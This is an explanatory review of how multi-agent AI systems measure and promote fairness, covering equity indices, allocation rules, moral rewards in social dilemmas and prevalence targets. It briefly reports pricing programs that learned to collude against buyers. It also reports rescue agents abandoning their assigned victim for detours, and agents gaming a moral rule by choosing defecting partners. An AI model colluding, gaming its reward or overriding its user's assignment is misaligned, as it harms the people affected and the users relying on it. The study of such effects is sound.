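Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the trained allocators with a simple policy that always made the move with the highest immediate equity. The simple policy averaged 0.71 and never visited the village of 25 people, although that village began the test with no water. The smallest delivery was 15,000 litres, which is about 14 litres a head in the largest village but 600 in the smallest. If everyone else had 200 litres, delivering 600 to each of the 25 would raise the Gini index from 0.011 to 0.021, so leaving them with nothing counts as more equitable by this measure.

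A calculation with the same villages shows how much an assessment of equity depends on listing people individually. In one distribution, the village of 25 people has no water and everyone else has 200 litres each. In the other, the largest village has 150 litres per person and everyone else has 200.

| Litres per head in the villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 | Equity over persons | Equity over villages |
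|---|---|---|
| 0, 200, 200, 200 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 200, 200, 200, 150 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The ranking of the two distributions reverses when the allocator counts villages instead of people. An allocator that counts people would leave 25 people without water to spare 1,050 others a shortage of 50 litres each. One that counts villages would accept that shortage to supply the 25, but it also gives each inhabitant of the smallest village 42 times the weight of someone in the largest. The second distribution uses about 10% less water, which does not affect either score.

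Counting persons seems right in principle, since people matter equally wherever they live. But combining that unit with the Gini index causes trouble here, because the index barely changes when a very small group has nothing. Maximin over persons would choose the second distribution, as would a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum. As a safeguard, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave one of their allocators a penalty that applies whenever the overall equity score falls below 0.7, but the distribution that leaves 25 people with no water scores 0.99 and avoids the penalty.

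Equity can also apply between social groups. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, by La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, borrows from British equality law the idea of protected attributes, which should not put anyone at a disadvantage. In its example, humans drive some of a city's cars and AI drives the others. The AI drivers plan better routes and coordinate with one another, so the city might reserve lanes for humans.

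Their test of demographic parity requires that drivers who differ only in the protected attribute have the same expected reward. A conditional version compares only drivers who share some legitimate factor, such as how fast their cars can go. Somebody has to decide which factors are legitimate, and accepting many factors can excuse most of the gap. The score for how far a system falls short of parity can understate the differences because it adds up positive and negative ones. One human driver who is 5 ahead and another who is 5 behind would cancel out.

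### The share or the final position

Most research on fair allocation compares the shares that recipients get and ignores what they had before. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, criticise this because patients differ in their chances of recovery before treatment, and pupils differ in what they already know. They contrast equality of opportunity, by which they mean equal treatment, with equality of outcome, which requires compensating people who start behind. Governments also disagree about this. The Fairer Scotland Duty obliges some public bodies to consider how to reduce unequal outcomes, while a US executive order of 2025 is titled "Restoring equality of opportunity and meritocracy".

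In Boehmer and Kreisel's model, the allocator hands out items that it cannot split. Recipient i starts with a benefit of bᵢ, receives a bundle of items Xᵢ and ends with bᵢ + uᵢ(Xᵢ). The usual test of fairness in such problems allows one recipient to envy another only if the envy would disappear once the other gave up a single item. Boehmer and Kreisel add the starting positions to this test. For every pair i and j in which j gets something, there must be an item r in j's bundle such that

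bᵢ + uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ bⱼ + uᵢ(Xⱼ without r).

Recipient i judges both bundles by i's own values.

Without starting positions, an allocator can always pass the test by letting recipients take turns picking their favourite remaining item. Adding starting positions can make the test impossible to pass. In Boehmer and Kreisel's example, there are four identical items and two recipients. One recipient starts at 1 and gains 3 from each item, and the other starts at 10 and gains 10 from each.

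| Items to the low starter and the high starter | Final positions | Total | Gini index of items | Gini index of final positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 7 and 30 | 37 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 and 20 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 and 0 | 13 and 10 | 23 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The low starter needs three items to catch up with the high starter's starting position. But the high starter values those items at 10 each. Even if the low starter gave one up, the high starter would see them as having 1 + 20 = 21, which is more than the high starter's own 20. With any other division, one of them has an even stronger complaint. The table also shows that the Gini index ranks the three divisions in opposite orders depending on whether it measures the items or the final positions.

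Boehmer and Kreisel prove that deciding whether a fair division exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. They therefore propose a weaker test. Before a recipient who started ahead compares their share with that of one who started behind, the test sets aside some of the second recipient's items as compensation, up to a limit that depends on the gap between their starting positions.

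An allocator can always meet this standard by changing the picking order. At first, only the recipients with the lowest starting position pick, and each of the others joins once everyone already picking has caught up with that recipient's starting level. In the example, the low starter picks three times and reaches 10, and then the high starter takes the last item.

Compared with two items each, this division raises the low starter from 7 to 10 but lowers the high starter from 30 to 20. The weaker test can also leave people who start slightly ahead far behind. In another of Boehmer and Kreisel's examples, three recipients start at 0, 0 and 10, and there are 100 items to divide. The first wants only one particular item, while the other two gain 50 from any item. The test permits giving the second recipient 99 items and the third none, so they end with 4,950 and 10. This is because the limit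 on compensation is calculated using the lowest value that any recipient who started further behind puts on each item, and the first recipient puts no value on those 99. More balanced allocations also pass, but the test alone doesn't require them.

The conflict disappears when people who start lower gain at least as much from every item as people who start higher, because the weaker test then guarantees the stricter one. Boehmer and Kreisel think this is realistic for many kinds of aid. They describe ARMMAN, an Indian charity with a limited number of weekly calls to keep new mothers engaged in its mobile health programme. A call probably helps a mother who has stopped listening more than it helps one who listens every week. The charity also has estimates of each mother's engagement on a common scale, and an allocator needs comparable starting positions to apply either test.

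### The worst service or the best one

Designers also need a baseline to compare what an allocation did for different groups. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, studied two measures with different baselines. Improvement is how much better a household does than it would with the service that helps it least. Regret is how much worse it does than it would with the service that helps it most. An allocation is fair by either measure if the average is the same across groups.

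Their result assumes that every household gets exactly one service, that each service has limited places, and that the benefit of every service to every household is a number on one scale. The proof rests on a simple identity. If a household gets benefit u, and its worst and best services would give it u_min and u_max, then

(u − u_min) + (u_max − u) = u_max − u_min.

Improvement and regret therefore add up to the household's range, whichever service it gets. The same is true of group averages, so when two groups' average ranges differ, no allocation can equalise both improvement and regret between them. Mashiat and colleagues also prove that some allocation favours one group on improvement and the other on regret, unless every possible allocation favours the same group on improvement.

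They tested this on 3,375 homeless households in a US metropolitan area, using records from 2007 to 2014. The services were transitional housing with intensive support for up to two years, rental housing for six months, and a shelter bed for a month or two. They defined a household's benefit from a service as the estimated probability that it would not need homeless services again within two years.

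The average range was 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for those with children. The actual allocation favoured households without children by 0.013 when measured by improvement, but favoured those with children by 0.016 when measured by regret. These gaps add up to 0.029, which matches the difference in ranges apart from rounding. The favoured group also changed with the measure in comparisons between households with and without a disability, and between Black and white men.

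These gaps are only one or two percentage points, and they depend on a model's predictions about services that the households never received. But the identity holds regardless of the data. Mashiat and colleagues found similar conflicts when they compared ratios instead of differences, although they proved these only for a simplified case.

Improvement seems the better standard for an agency that must show what its spending achieved for each group. Regret is closer to the complaint of a family that didn't get the service it knows would have helped. An agency that reports only one of these measures can truthfully claim to favour neither group even when the other measure shows a gap between them.

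### Each round or a lifetime

The period over which equity is measured can also reverse which allocation ranks as more equal. Suppose an allocator shares 10 units between two recipients in each of two rounds. It can give the first recipient 6 and the second 4 in both rounds, or give all 10 to the first recipient in one round and all 10 to the second in the other. In each round, the Gini index is 0.1 for the steady division and 0.5 for taking turns. Over both rounds, the steady division still scores 0.1, but taking turns scores 0 because each recipient has received 10.

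Drinking water can't be shared fairly by taking turns, as a holiday home can, because a double ration next month doesn't help someone who has none today. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite legal requirements that equity hold at all times during droughts. Their allocators maximise average equity over the whole run, but equity is scored separately at each moment, so a later surplus does not cancel an earlier shortage.

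Pursuing equity at each moment was a poor way to achieve it. The simple policy, which ignored how the villages would consume their water, often fell below the 0.7 line. One trained allocator, which could make any move within 0.1 of the best immediate equity, averaged 0.84 and dropped below the line once. The allocator with the penalty for low equity averaged 0.81 and stayed above the line, so it avoided the worst moments with only a small loss in average equity, at least from this starting point. Across 1,000 random starting points, both allocators averaged about 0.82 and spent between 5% and 6% of the time below the line.

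A longer period can also settle part of the dispute about starting positions. A pupil may start behind because of how earlier schools allocated their teachers. If the period includes those years, extra help now is part of an equal division over the pupil's whole education.

### How institutions choose

Institutions have long allocated scarce goods by rules that, as Das points out, don't correspond directly to the sum, maximin or the Nash product. Political philosophers study such rules as "local justice", and Das draws on Jon Elster's book *Local Justice* (1992).

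Some of these rules ignore how much anyone benefits. Institutions have used waiting lists, lotteries, quotas based on status, and age and sex, as in "women and children first". Other rules depend on the recipient's welfare, and Das distinguishes three. They can be illustrated by a hospital with one treatment and three patients:

| Patient | Welfare without treatment | Welfare with treatment | Gain | Rule that selects this patient |
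|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 | Greatest need |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 4 | Greatest increase |
| R | 8 | 9 | 1 | Best outcome |

Most US homelessness services give priority to people with the greatest need, as do the waiting lists for organs from deceased donors. Battlefield medics give priority to those who would improve most with treatment, passing over both those who will recover anyway and those they can't save. Some selective public schools give priority to those likely to have the best outcomes, admitting children who are already gifted even if the school helps them little. Defenders of such schools often appeal to desert, the idea that the children have earned their places.

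In this example, serving the greatest increase gives the same result as maximizing the sum, and serving the greatest need gives the same result as maximin. But no measure that satisfies efficiency, impartiality and the Pigou-Dalton principle would choose R. When there are several kinds of treatment, serving the greatest increase first may not maximize the sum. Suppose one patient would gain 10 from surgery or 9 from a drug, another would gain 8 from surgery or 1 from the drug, and the hospital can provide each treatment once. Serving the greatest increase first sends the first patient to surgery, for a total gain of 11. Swapping the treatments would raise the total to 17.

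Institutions can have reasons for allocating resources a certain way that a score for the final distribution leaves out. Das notes that giving organs to less sick patients earlier might produce better results overall. Transplant services still put the sickest first, because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them, which would harm social cohesion. A designer who replaced that rule with a welfare function would probably improve the measured outcomes but take away people's reassurance that society won't abandon them.

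Long use does not make a rule just, though. Das lists power and influence among the principles that institutions have followed, and gives the example of university places for the children of alumni. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that decided which patients would get dialysis relied heavily on judgements of social worth that reflected its members' biases. Das also warns that locally fair decisions can add up to harm for one group. A family could narrowly miss out on housing, a school place and medical care under three defensible rules, and no institution would be responsible for the combined effect.

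Rules that mix several principles can also be inconsistent. Suppose a housing office gives priority to the applicant with greater need if their scores differ by more than 2 points, and otherwise to whoever has waited longer. Applicant K has a need score of 9 and has waited one year, L has 7 and two years, and M has 5 and three years. L comes before K, and M before L, because each pair's scores are within 2 points and the first has waited longer. But K comes before M, because their scores are 4 points apart. A caseworker who compares two files at a time may never notice the inconsistency, while a program that has to choose among all three will make a choice that depends on the order in which it compares them. Combining need and waiting time into a single score would remove the inconsistency, but the designer would then have to decide how many points of need a year of waiting is worth.

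## Which actions count as good

The designer of a population of agents that share, bargain or help one another has to choose an equity measure and also decide which actions to prioritise.

### Type, result and influence

The simplest method is to label an action by its type. Sharing and keeping a promise count as good and stealing counts as bad, whatever happens afterwards. A program can check such a label immediately, for example by testing whether an offer in the ultimatum game is half of the total. A designer can instead label an action by the benefits and harms it brings to the people it affects. This requires a prediction of those effects, and an equity measure if the action affects several people.

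An action can also count as good because of how it influences others' behavior, a result that a score for a single meeting leaves out. Suppose an agent offers 0.5 to a lenient responder who would have accepted 0.1. The offer is a fair type of action and results in an equal split. But the responder learns that it loses nothing by being lenient, and when enough responders are lenient, proposers gain from low offers. The offer may therefore be bad when judged by its influence.

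Labels also differ in what they imply about agents that don't perform the action. Leaving a required action undone is wrong and doing it earns no special credit, whereas nobody can complain if an agent leaves a merely praiseworthy action undone. J. O. Urmson's essay *Saints and Heroes* (1958) gave the standard example of a praiseworthy action, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save comrades who would admire the act but could not have demanded it.

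In the ultimatum game, an offer of 0.5 might be required and an offer of 0.7 praiseworthy. Refusing 0.1 is harder to classify, since the responder gives up money to defend a norm that mostly benefits others. A designer who labels all of these actions good loses the distinction between required and praiseworthy actions. Unless the reward formula separates the two, an agent could make up for one offer of 0.1 with two offers of 0.7.

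### Honouring a value or promoting it

In his essay *Consequentialism* (1991), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished between honouring a value in one's own conduct and promoting it so that there is more of it in the world. Someone who thinks it matters above all that people understand the universe could honour that value by studying, or promote it by campaigning for education, even if the campaign left little time to study.

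The two conflict in cases like this one. Four agents each propose a split to a different responder, and three of them always offer 0.1. If the fourth offers 0.5, the others keep offering 0.1. If the fourth also offers 0.1, its responder gets angry and warns the other responders, who stop accepting low offers, so the other three proposers switch to 0.5.

| The fourth agent offers | Fair offers | Its own responder gets | The other three responders get |
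|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 each |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 each |

An agent that honours fairness offers 0.5, because the others are responsible for their own offers, while an agent that promotes fairness offers 0.1. A designer builds the first by rewarding it for its own fair offers, and the second by rewarding it for the number of fair offers in the whole population.

Pettit defended promotion, partly because it is simpler. Everyone agrees that some values should be promoted, so those who want to honour other values need two kinds of response where one might do. Critics of honouring add that it can look like avoiding personal wrongdoing while leaving three other people worse off. The main objection to promotion is that the fourth responder gets 0.1 for the sake of strangers without having agreed to it.

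Promotion also depends on predicting how the other proposers will respond. If a low offer makes all three of them switch to fair offers with probability p, and otherwise none of them, it produces 3p fair offers on average. The agent could guarantee one fair offer by making it itself, so the low offer does better only when p is above one third. Designers also often deploy many copies of one agent. If all four proposers are copies and each expects its own low offer to make the others fair, all four make low offers.

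### Four moral rewards

Agents behave differently depending on which of these kinds of label they learn from. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turns three moral traditions into rewards for agents that play simple games in pairs. In the best-known of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. A player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

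The table gives the rewards, where r is the agent's own points, s is its partner's points and ξ is set to 5. The points in the headings come from the team's later experiments.

| Agent | Moral reward | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Only the partner defects (0, 4) | Only the agent defects (4, 0) | Both defect (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | r + s | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological | −ξ for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
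| Virtue: equality | 1 − \|r − s\| ÷ (r + s) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Virtue: kindness | ξ for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on results. The kindness reward depends only on the type of action, while the deontological reward also depends on the partner's last move. None directly rewards influence. The equality reward has the same levelling-down problem as the Gini index, because mutual defection scores as high as mutual cooperation even though it gives each player only a third as much.

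In the 2023 experiments, the researchers trained each pair of agents for 10,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents always cooperated, both with one another and with selfish agents, which learned only from their own points and exploited them in every run.

Equality agents protected themselves better against selfish agents, with whom they always ended in mutual defection. But they also ended in mutual defection in half their runs against each other, and they exploited the other moral agents in 15% to 20% of runs. The equality reward therefore produced less equality than rewards that were not based on equality. Tennant and colleagues attributed part of this to slow learning, since equality agents moved towards full cooperation with longer training.

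The deontological reward failed in another way once agents could choose their partners. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) built populations of 16 agents from nine types, including selfish and malicious ones. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type. Each agent saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and then played.

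With a utilitarian or a kind majority, cooperation reached about 70%. With a deontological majority it settled at about 60%, although the deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. They had learned to pick partners who defect, because this was the safest way to avoid breaking their rule against defecting on cooperators. Every agent made a random move 5% of the time, and a deontological agent received a penalty of 5 for randomly defecting against a cooperator but none for randomly defecting against a defector.

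The defectors exploited the deontological agents, which earned the fewest points of any type. In Pettit's terms, the deontological agents honoured their norm almost perfectly while giving the most antisocial agents in the population a steady supply of points. The problem was partly the label, which covered how an agent treats its partner but not how it chooses one. An agent can satisfy any rule against treating certain people in a certain way by avoiding those people.

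The equality agents had the best influence on selfish ones. A selfish agent surrounded by them cooperated nearly 40% of the time, while one surrounded by utilitarians cooperated only about 10% of the time by the end. The equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, and the researchers think this drove the selfish agent's behaviour. How well an agent behaves is therefore a poor guide to how well it gets others to behave.

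*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the utilitarian and deontological rewards to train a small language model. The prompt described the prisoner's dilemma without naming it and asked for the action that would score the most points, so the moral rewards worked against the instruction. The model still learned the moral strategies. Training could also undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

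### Fair proposers and strict responders

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the influence of different good actions. Its model is an ultimatum game with 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, plus AI agents in either role. The humans are simulated, so the results concern a theory of how people learn. Offers and thresholds are again either 0.5 or 0.1, but nobody changes roles.

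Now and then a simulated human compares earnings with another player in the same role, human or AI, and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gain)),

where the gain is how much more the other player earns. The number β, the strength of selection, sets how closely people follow the money. For a gain of 0.4, the probability of copying is 51% at β = 0.1, 98% at β = 10 and practically 100% at β = 100.

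Song and colleagues first tested AI agents that never change their behaviour. At β = 0.1, a single AI responder that refused low offers was enough to make both human groups fair, meaning that proposers offered 0.5 and responders insisted on it. A single AI proposer that always offered 0.5 led the human proposers to do the same, but only some of the human responders insisted on it. At β = 100, AI proposers that offered 0.5 had no effect on either group, while AI responders that refused low offers succeeded once there were about 58 of them.

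The difference comes from how each kind of agent affects other players' earnings. A fair offer always earns the proposer 0.5, while a low one earns 0.9 if the responder accepts it. Low offers therefore earn more on average when fewer than four ninths of responders are strict, and each strict AI responder raises the strict share. Fair AI proposers give strict and lenient responders the same 0.5, so responders gain nothing by becoming strict and that share doesn't change.

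When all the human proposers are fair, strict responders earn the same as lenient ones, so responders copy each other at random. A strict AI responder that never changes still pushes this copying towards strictness, because people can copy it but it never copies them.

Fair proposers could replace some of the strict responders. At β = 100, 38 fair proposers and 20 strict responders worked as well as 58 strict responders alone, though the total number of AI agents was the same.

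To improve on the fair proposer, Song and colleagues designed an AI that is given each responder's threshold in advance. It offers 0.5 to responders who would refuse anything less and 0.1 to everyone else. Lenient responders earn less than strict ones, so people have a reason to become strict. At β = 100, about eight of these discriminating proposers were enough to make both human groups fair.

The exact numbers are doubtful. With 58 strict AI responders and 100 lenient humans, a low offer earns more on average (0.57) than a fair one (0.50), so fairness could only spread through a very long run of unlikely copying. Calculating by hand from the model's formulas gives tipping points of about 76 strict responders and 13 discriminating proposers. Discriminating proposers are far more effective under either set of numbers.

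Discriminating proposers were less reliable across settings than agents with fixed behaviour. When Song and colleagues varied the offers, the number of agents and β, populations with discriminating proposers became almost completely fair in about half of the combinations, compared with 88% for those with fixed agents. The comparison favours the fixed agents because most of their combinations included strict responders as well as fair proposers.

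### Does the discriminating proposer act well?

A proposer that wanted only money and knew what everyone would accept would make exactly the same offers as the agent that spreads fairness, so no one could tell the two apart by their individual actions.

If an agent ought to honour fairness, the discriminating proposer acts badly. It gives some people a tenth of the sum because they would not insist on more, and they may accept so little because they need the money. They have not treated anyone unfairly themselves. A defender could argue that they share responsibility for the unfairness others suffer, because their leniency makes low offers profitable, but a small share of the blame hardly justifies losing four fifths of a fair offer.

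The case for the agent as a promoter of fairness rests on how much responders receive in total. Suppose ten discriminating proposers join 100 people, and all 110 offer 0.1 to lenient responders. In a round of 110 meetings, the responders receive 11. If the ten always offered 0.5 and the people went on as before, the responders would receive 15, which is 4 more. Once everyone is fair, they receive 55, which is 40 more than that. One round after the change therefore makes up for ten rounds of the agent's low offers, and from then on the agent offers 0.5 to everybody.

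All of this depends on people actually changing, because in a population that stays lenient, the agent only adds to the unfair offers. The evidence that people would change comes from a simulation in which they only copy higher earners and the agent never misjudges anyone. Real people who receive 0.1 from a machine that gives their neighbour 0.5 might learn to be strict, or they might learn to avoid the machine. For now, the agent acts badly by the standard of honouring, while the idea that it acts well by the standard of promoting remains a promising hypothesis.

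### When a good type of action does harm

Strict responders avoid treating any responder unfairly, but each refusal destroys the whole sum. The measures of equity disagree about whether that can be worth it:

| Outcome | Proposer and responder get | Total | Lowest benefit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder accepts 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Responder refuses 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
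| Responder accepts 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Within a single meeting, refusal is the worst outcome on all three measures. If it leads the proposer to offer 0.5 in later meetings, the lowest benefit rises by 0.4 each time, so one fair offer more than makes up for the 0.1 lost by refusing. The same is true of the product. But the total is 1 whether the responder accepts a fair offer or a low one, so later fair offers never make up for a refusal on that measure. A designer who measures results by total benefit therefore has no reason to prioritise refusals, however many fair offers they lead to. The equality reward used by Tennant and colleagues is undefined for a refusal, because both players get 0 points and the formula divides zero by zero.

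Cooperation can be harmful too. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The utilitarian, equality and kindness rewards are all at their highest when both do so, and the deontological reward penalises a seller for undercutting a rival that kept its price up. Suppose also that buyers gain 10 in total if both sellers charge low prices and 4 if both charge high ones. Buyers and sellers together then gain 12 with low prices and 10 with high ones, so a utilitarian reward that includes the buyers favours low prices.

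Agents can learn to cooperate at others' expense without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. A designer who rewards "cooperation" therefore has to specify who is cooperating and whom it harms.

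### Agents that depart from their assignment

An agent may also have to choose between keeping a promise and taking an unexpected chance to do good. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) studied this choice with a simulated rescue vehicle. The user assigns it one of five victims, each with a deadline after which rescue is impossible. The vehicle can carry two people, and the agent's moral rules forbid entering hazardous areas.

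The researchers compared five agents over 1,000 random maps. The results below come from the version in which hazardous areas did not slow the vehicle down:

| Agent | Makes detours for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects its assignment | Rescued the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81% |
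| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 51% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81% |

The dutiful agent makes a detour for an extra rescue only if doing so breaks no rule, improves the overall score and leaves enough time to rescue the assigned victim. It treats the assigned rescue as required and the extra one as praiseworthy, so it never gives up the assigned rescue to make the extra one. It rescued 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent.

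The experiment can't separate the value of keeping promises from the value of looking ahead, because its utilitarian agents are short-sighted. Their score adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death. They compare the situation now with the situation just after picking up the extra person. If the assigned victim dies after that, the death does not count and the detour looks worthwhile. An agent that scored the whole mission in advance would turn down many of these detours without any sense of duty.

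The rule against entering hazardous areas can also prevent rescues. In this version, the hazardous areas did no damage, but the deontic and dutiful agents still avoided them, and each lost the assigned victim on 19% of the maps. The amoral agent lost none. When hazards did slow the vehicle, the deontic agent rescued the assigned victim more often than the amoral agent, 81% to 73%. The rule is useful when the areas are dangerous, but an agent that labels actions only by type cannot detect when they are harmless.

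The dutiful agent would also refuse a detour that saved two strangers but let the assigned victim die. Many people would want a rescuer to honor the commitment to the assigned victim, and many others would want the two strangers saved. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not rank their agents from less to more moral, and the results do not support such a ranking.

### Moral systems that approve of their own followers

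In most populations, agents judge one another, so they do not need a designer to label actions. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) examined which ways of judging sustain cooperation among strangers in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. In their model, a moral system consists of a strategy and a norm. The strategy determines whether a player cooperates, given both players' reputations, and the norm determines whether observers then call that player good or bad. There are 16 strategies and 65,536 norms, which make 1,048,576 systems.

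The researchers tested all of them in the prisoner's dilemma and two related kinds of game to see how often followers cooperate and whether players with another strategy could do better. A group of 1,024 systems stood out as both cooperative and stable. In all of them, players in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and observers call a player good if and only if that player does what the strategy prescribes.

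Because conduct and judgement agree in this way, observers can recognise the strategy's followers. If observers instead praise every act of cooperation, a player who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad name, while one who helps everybody keeps a good one. This punishes players for defending the system, and players with other strategies can take over.

When errors of judgement were very rare, only 256 systems were stable in every game. In these systems, a player with a bad reputation makes amends by cooperating with anyone. Under the scoring used earlier, if both partners have bad reputations, a player who makes amends earns 3 points, regains a good reputation and then earns 3 more, for a total of 6. A player who defects earns 4 but keeps the bad reputation, then earns 0 while making amends, for a total of 4.

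A stable moral system's approval does not show that an action is good, because the stable systems approve of their own followers by construction. One of them resembles an honour culture, in which people who have lost their standing win it back by defecting against everybody. It is stable in two of the three kinds of game, and Peña and colleagues describe it as one of several ways a society can settle into cooperation. A norm that counts low offers to lenient responders as good would likewise approve of the discriminating proposer.

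The test also keeps the norm fixed while rival players try other strategies, so it does not show whether people would prefer a different standard of judgement. And it assumes that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* reports that in a population with distinct groups, cooperation can be fair or unfair, depending on the norms for judging behaviour within and between groups. Fewer of those norms led to fair cooperation when the agents learned by reinforcement.

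## How widespread good behaviour should be

A designer who knows which actions to promote still has to set a prevalence target, the lowest share that counts as success. If an evaluator counts m items and k of them qualify, the system meets a target τ when k/m ≥ τ. The items can be agents, actions or the people affected, and the same conduct can meet or miss the target depending on which of these the evaluator counts.

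Suppose ten agents make ten offers each in the ultimatum game, spread over ten recipients who get ten offers each and accept everything. Ninety of the offers are 0.5 and ten are 0.1:

| Who makes the ten low offers, and to whom | Agents who are always fair | Fair offers | Recipients who average at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all to the same recipient | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One agent, one to each recipient | 90% | 90% | 100% |
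| Every agent makes one, each to a different recipient | 0% | 90% | 100% |

All three patterns meet a target of 90% fair offers. The last one fails a target of 90% fair agents, unless the designer counts an agent as fair when nine in ten of its offers are fair. Every agent then qualifies. Only a count of recipients reveals the person who gets 0.1 every time.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Researchers who simulate how norms arise usually count a norm as having emerged once more than 90% of agents comply with it. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) used this threshold in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, where simulated agents decide whether a phone should ring. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) used it in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* for norms in a simulated pandemic. Both papers cite Jordi Delgado's *Emergence of Social Conventions in Complex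 Networks* (2002) for this figure.

Researchers commonly trace the 90% threshold further back, to James Kittock's *Emergent Conventions and the Structure of Multi-Agent Systems* (1995). Kittock wanted to know how quickly agents settle on a shared convention in different networks, so he needed a criterion for when they had settled. Driving on the left or the right is the standard example of such a convention. Neither side is morally better, and 90% agreement is a reasonable sign that a population has settled on one. Kittock was not arguing that society can tolerate 10% of people behaving badly.

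The threshold also applies to any behaviour, good or bad. In one of the societies that Agrawal and colleagues simulated, agents cared equally about everyone affected and explained their decisions to one another. The norm that emerged was to ring for every call, even in libraries and meetings. This norm raised the agents' average payoff to 1.94, from 1.21 among agents that gave no explanations. The case for calling it a good norm rests on those payoffs, which the researchers set themselves, rather than on how common it was.

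Two societies can both pass the threshold and have very different death rates. In one society of agents studied by Tzeng and colleagues, which relied on forced quarantine, 96% of infected agents stayed at home. In another, where agents also hinted at their disapproval, 99% did. About 20% of the agents died in the first society and 2% in the second. Much of that gap may come from vaccination, which reached 37% in the first society and 94% in the second. The share of infected agents who stay at home doesn't measure vaccination.

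The target for how many agents should behave well has to depend on how the rest affect others. If only 90% of drivers stopped at red lights, the other 10% would make the roads deadly. Hospitals, however, can get enough blood even if far fewer than 90% of adults donate.

### What the last few percent cost

Cimpeanu and colleagues calculated what different targets would cost an outside investor. Their 10,000 agents occupy a 100 by 100 square grid whose opposite edges join, so each agent has four neighbours. Four strategies combine a fair or low offer with a strict or lenient response, and a quarter of the agents start with each. In each generation, all agents play their neighbours and add up their earnings. Each agent then compares its earnings with those of one random neighbour. The more that neighbour earned, the more likely the agent is to copy its strategy. With a small probability, called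 the exploration rate, an agent picks a strategy at random instead.

The investor can reward all fair proposers, all strict responders, or only agents who are both. Each payment adds θ to an agent's earnings. With population-wide monitoring, the investor pays every agent with the chosen behaviour when their share of the population is at or below a threshold, and otherwise pays nobody. With local monitoring, the investor pays an agent with that behaviour only if the share of its neighbours who also have it is at or below a threshold.

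Success means a minimum share of agents who make fair offers, whether or not they would refuse low ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues ran each combination of settings 30 times for 500 generations and measured fairness over the last 25. The cheapest schemes cost the following, in units of the sum that two players divide:

| Exploration rate | Minimum share of fair offers | Population-wide monitoring | Local monitoring |
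|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75% | 530 | 1,395 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 530 | 1,395 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 999 | 1,395 |
| 1% | 75% | 750 | 3,794 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,747 | 4,352 |
| 1% | 99% | 487,514 | 5,957 |
| 20% | 75% | 358,089 | 150,777 |
| 20% | 90% or 99% | not reached | not reached |

At 1% exploration with population-wide monitoring, raising the target from 90% to 99% multiplies the cost by 279. The settings of the cheapest schemes explain the jump. For the 75% and 90% targets, the investor pays agents who are both fair and strict, and stops once they exceed 30% of the population. About 2,500 agents start out that way. Paying each of them once costs 750 at 0.3 per agent and 1,750 at 0.7, which almost exactly match the total costs. Apparently, a single round of bonuses was enough, and the population then reached the target through imitation.

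For a target of 99%, the cheapest scheme pays 0.1 to every fair, strict agent in every generation, so the investor keeps paying nearly the whole population instead of paying only to start a change. This would cost 500,000 if all 10,000 agents qualified throughout.

That also makes the figure of 487,514 depend on when the simulation ends. Running this scheme for twice as long would roughly double its cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues think the stopping point matters little, because spending in the final generation was never more than 0.2% of the total, but a constant payment over 500 generations would produce exactly that percentage.

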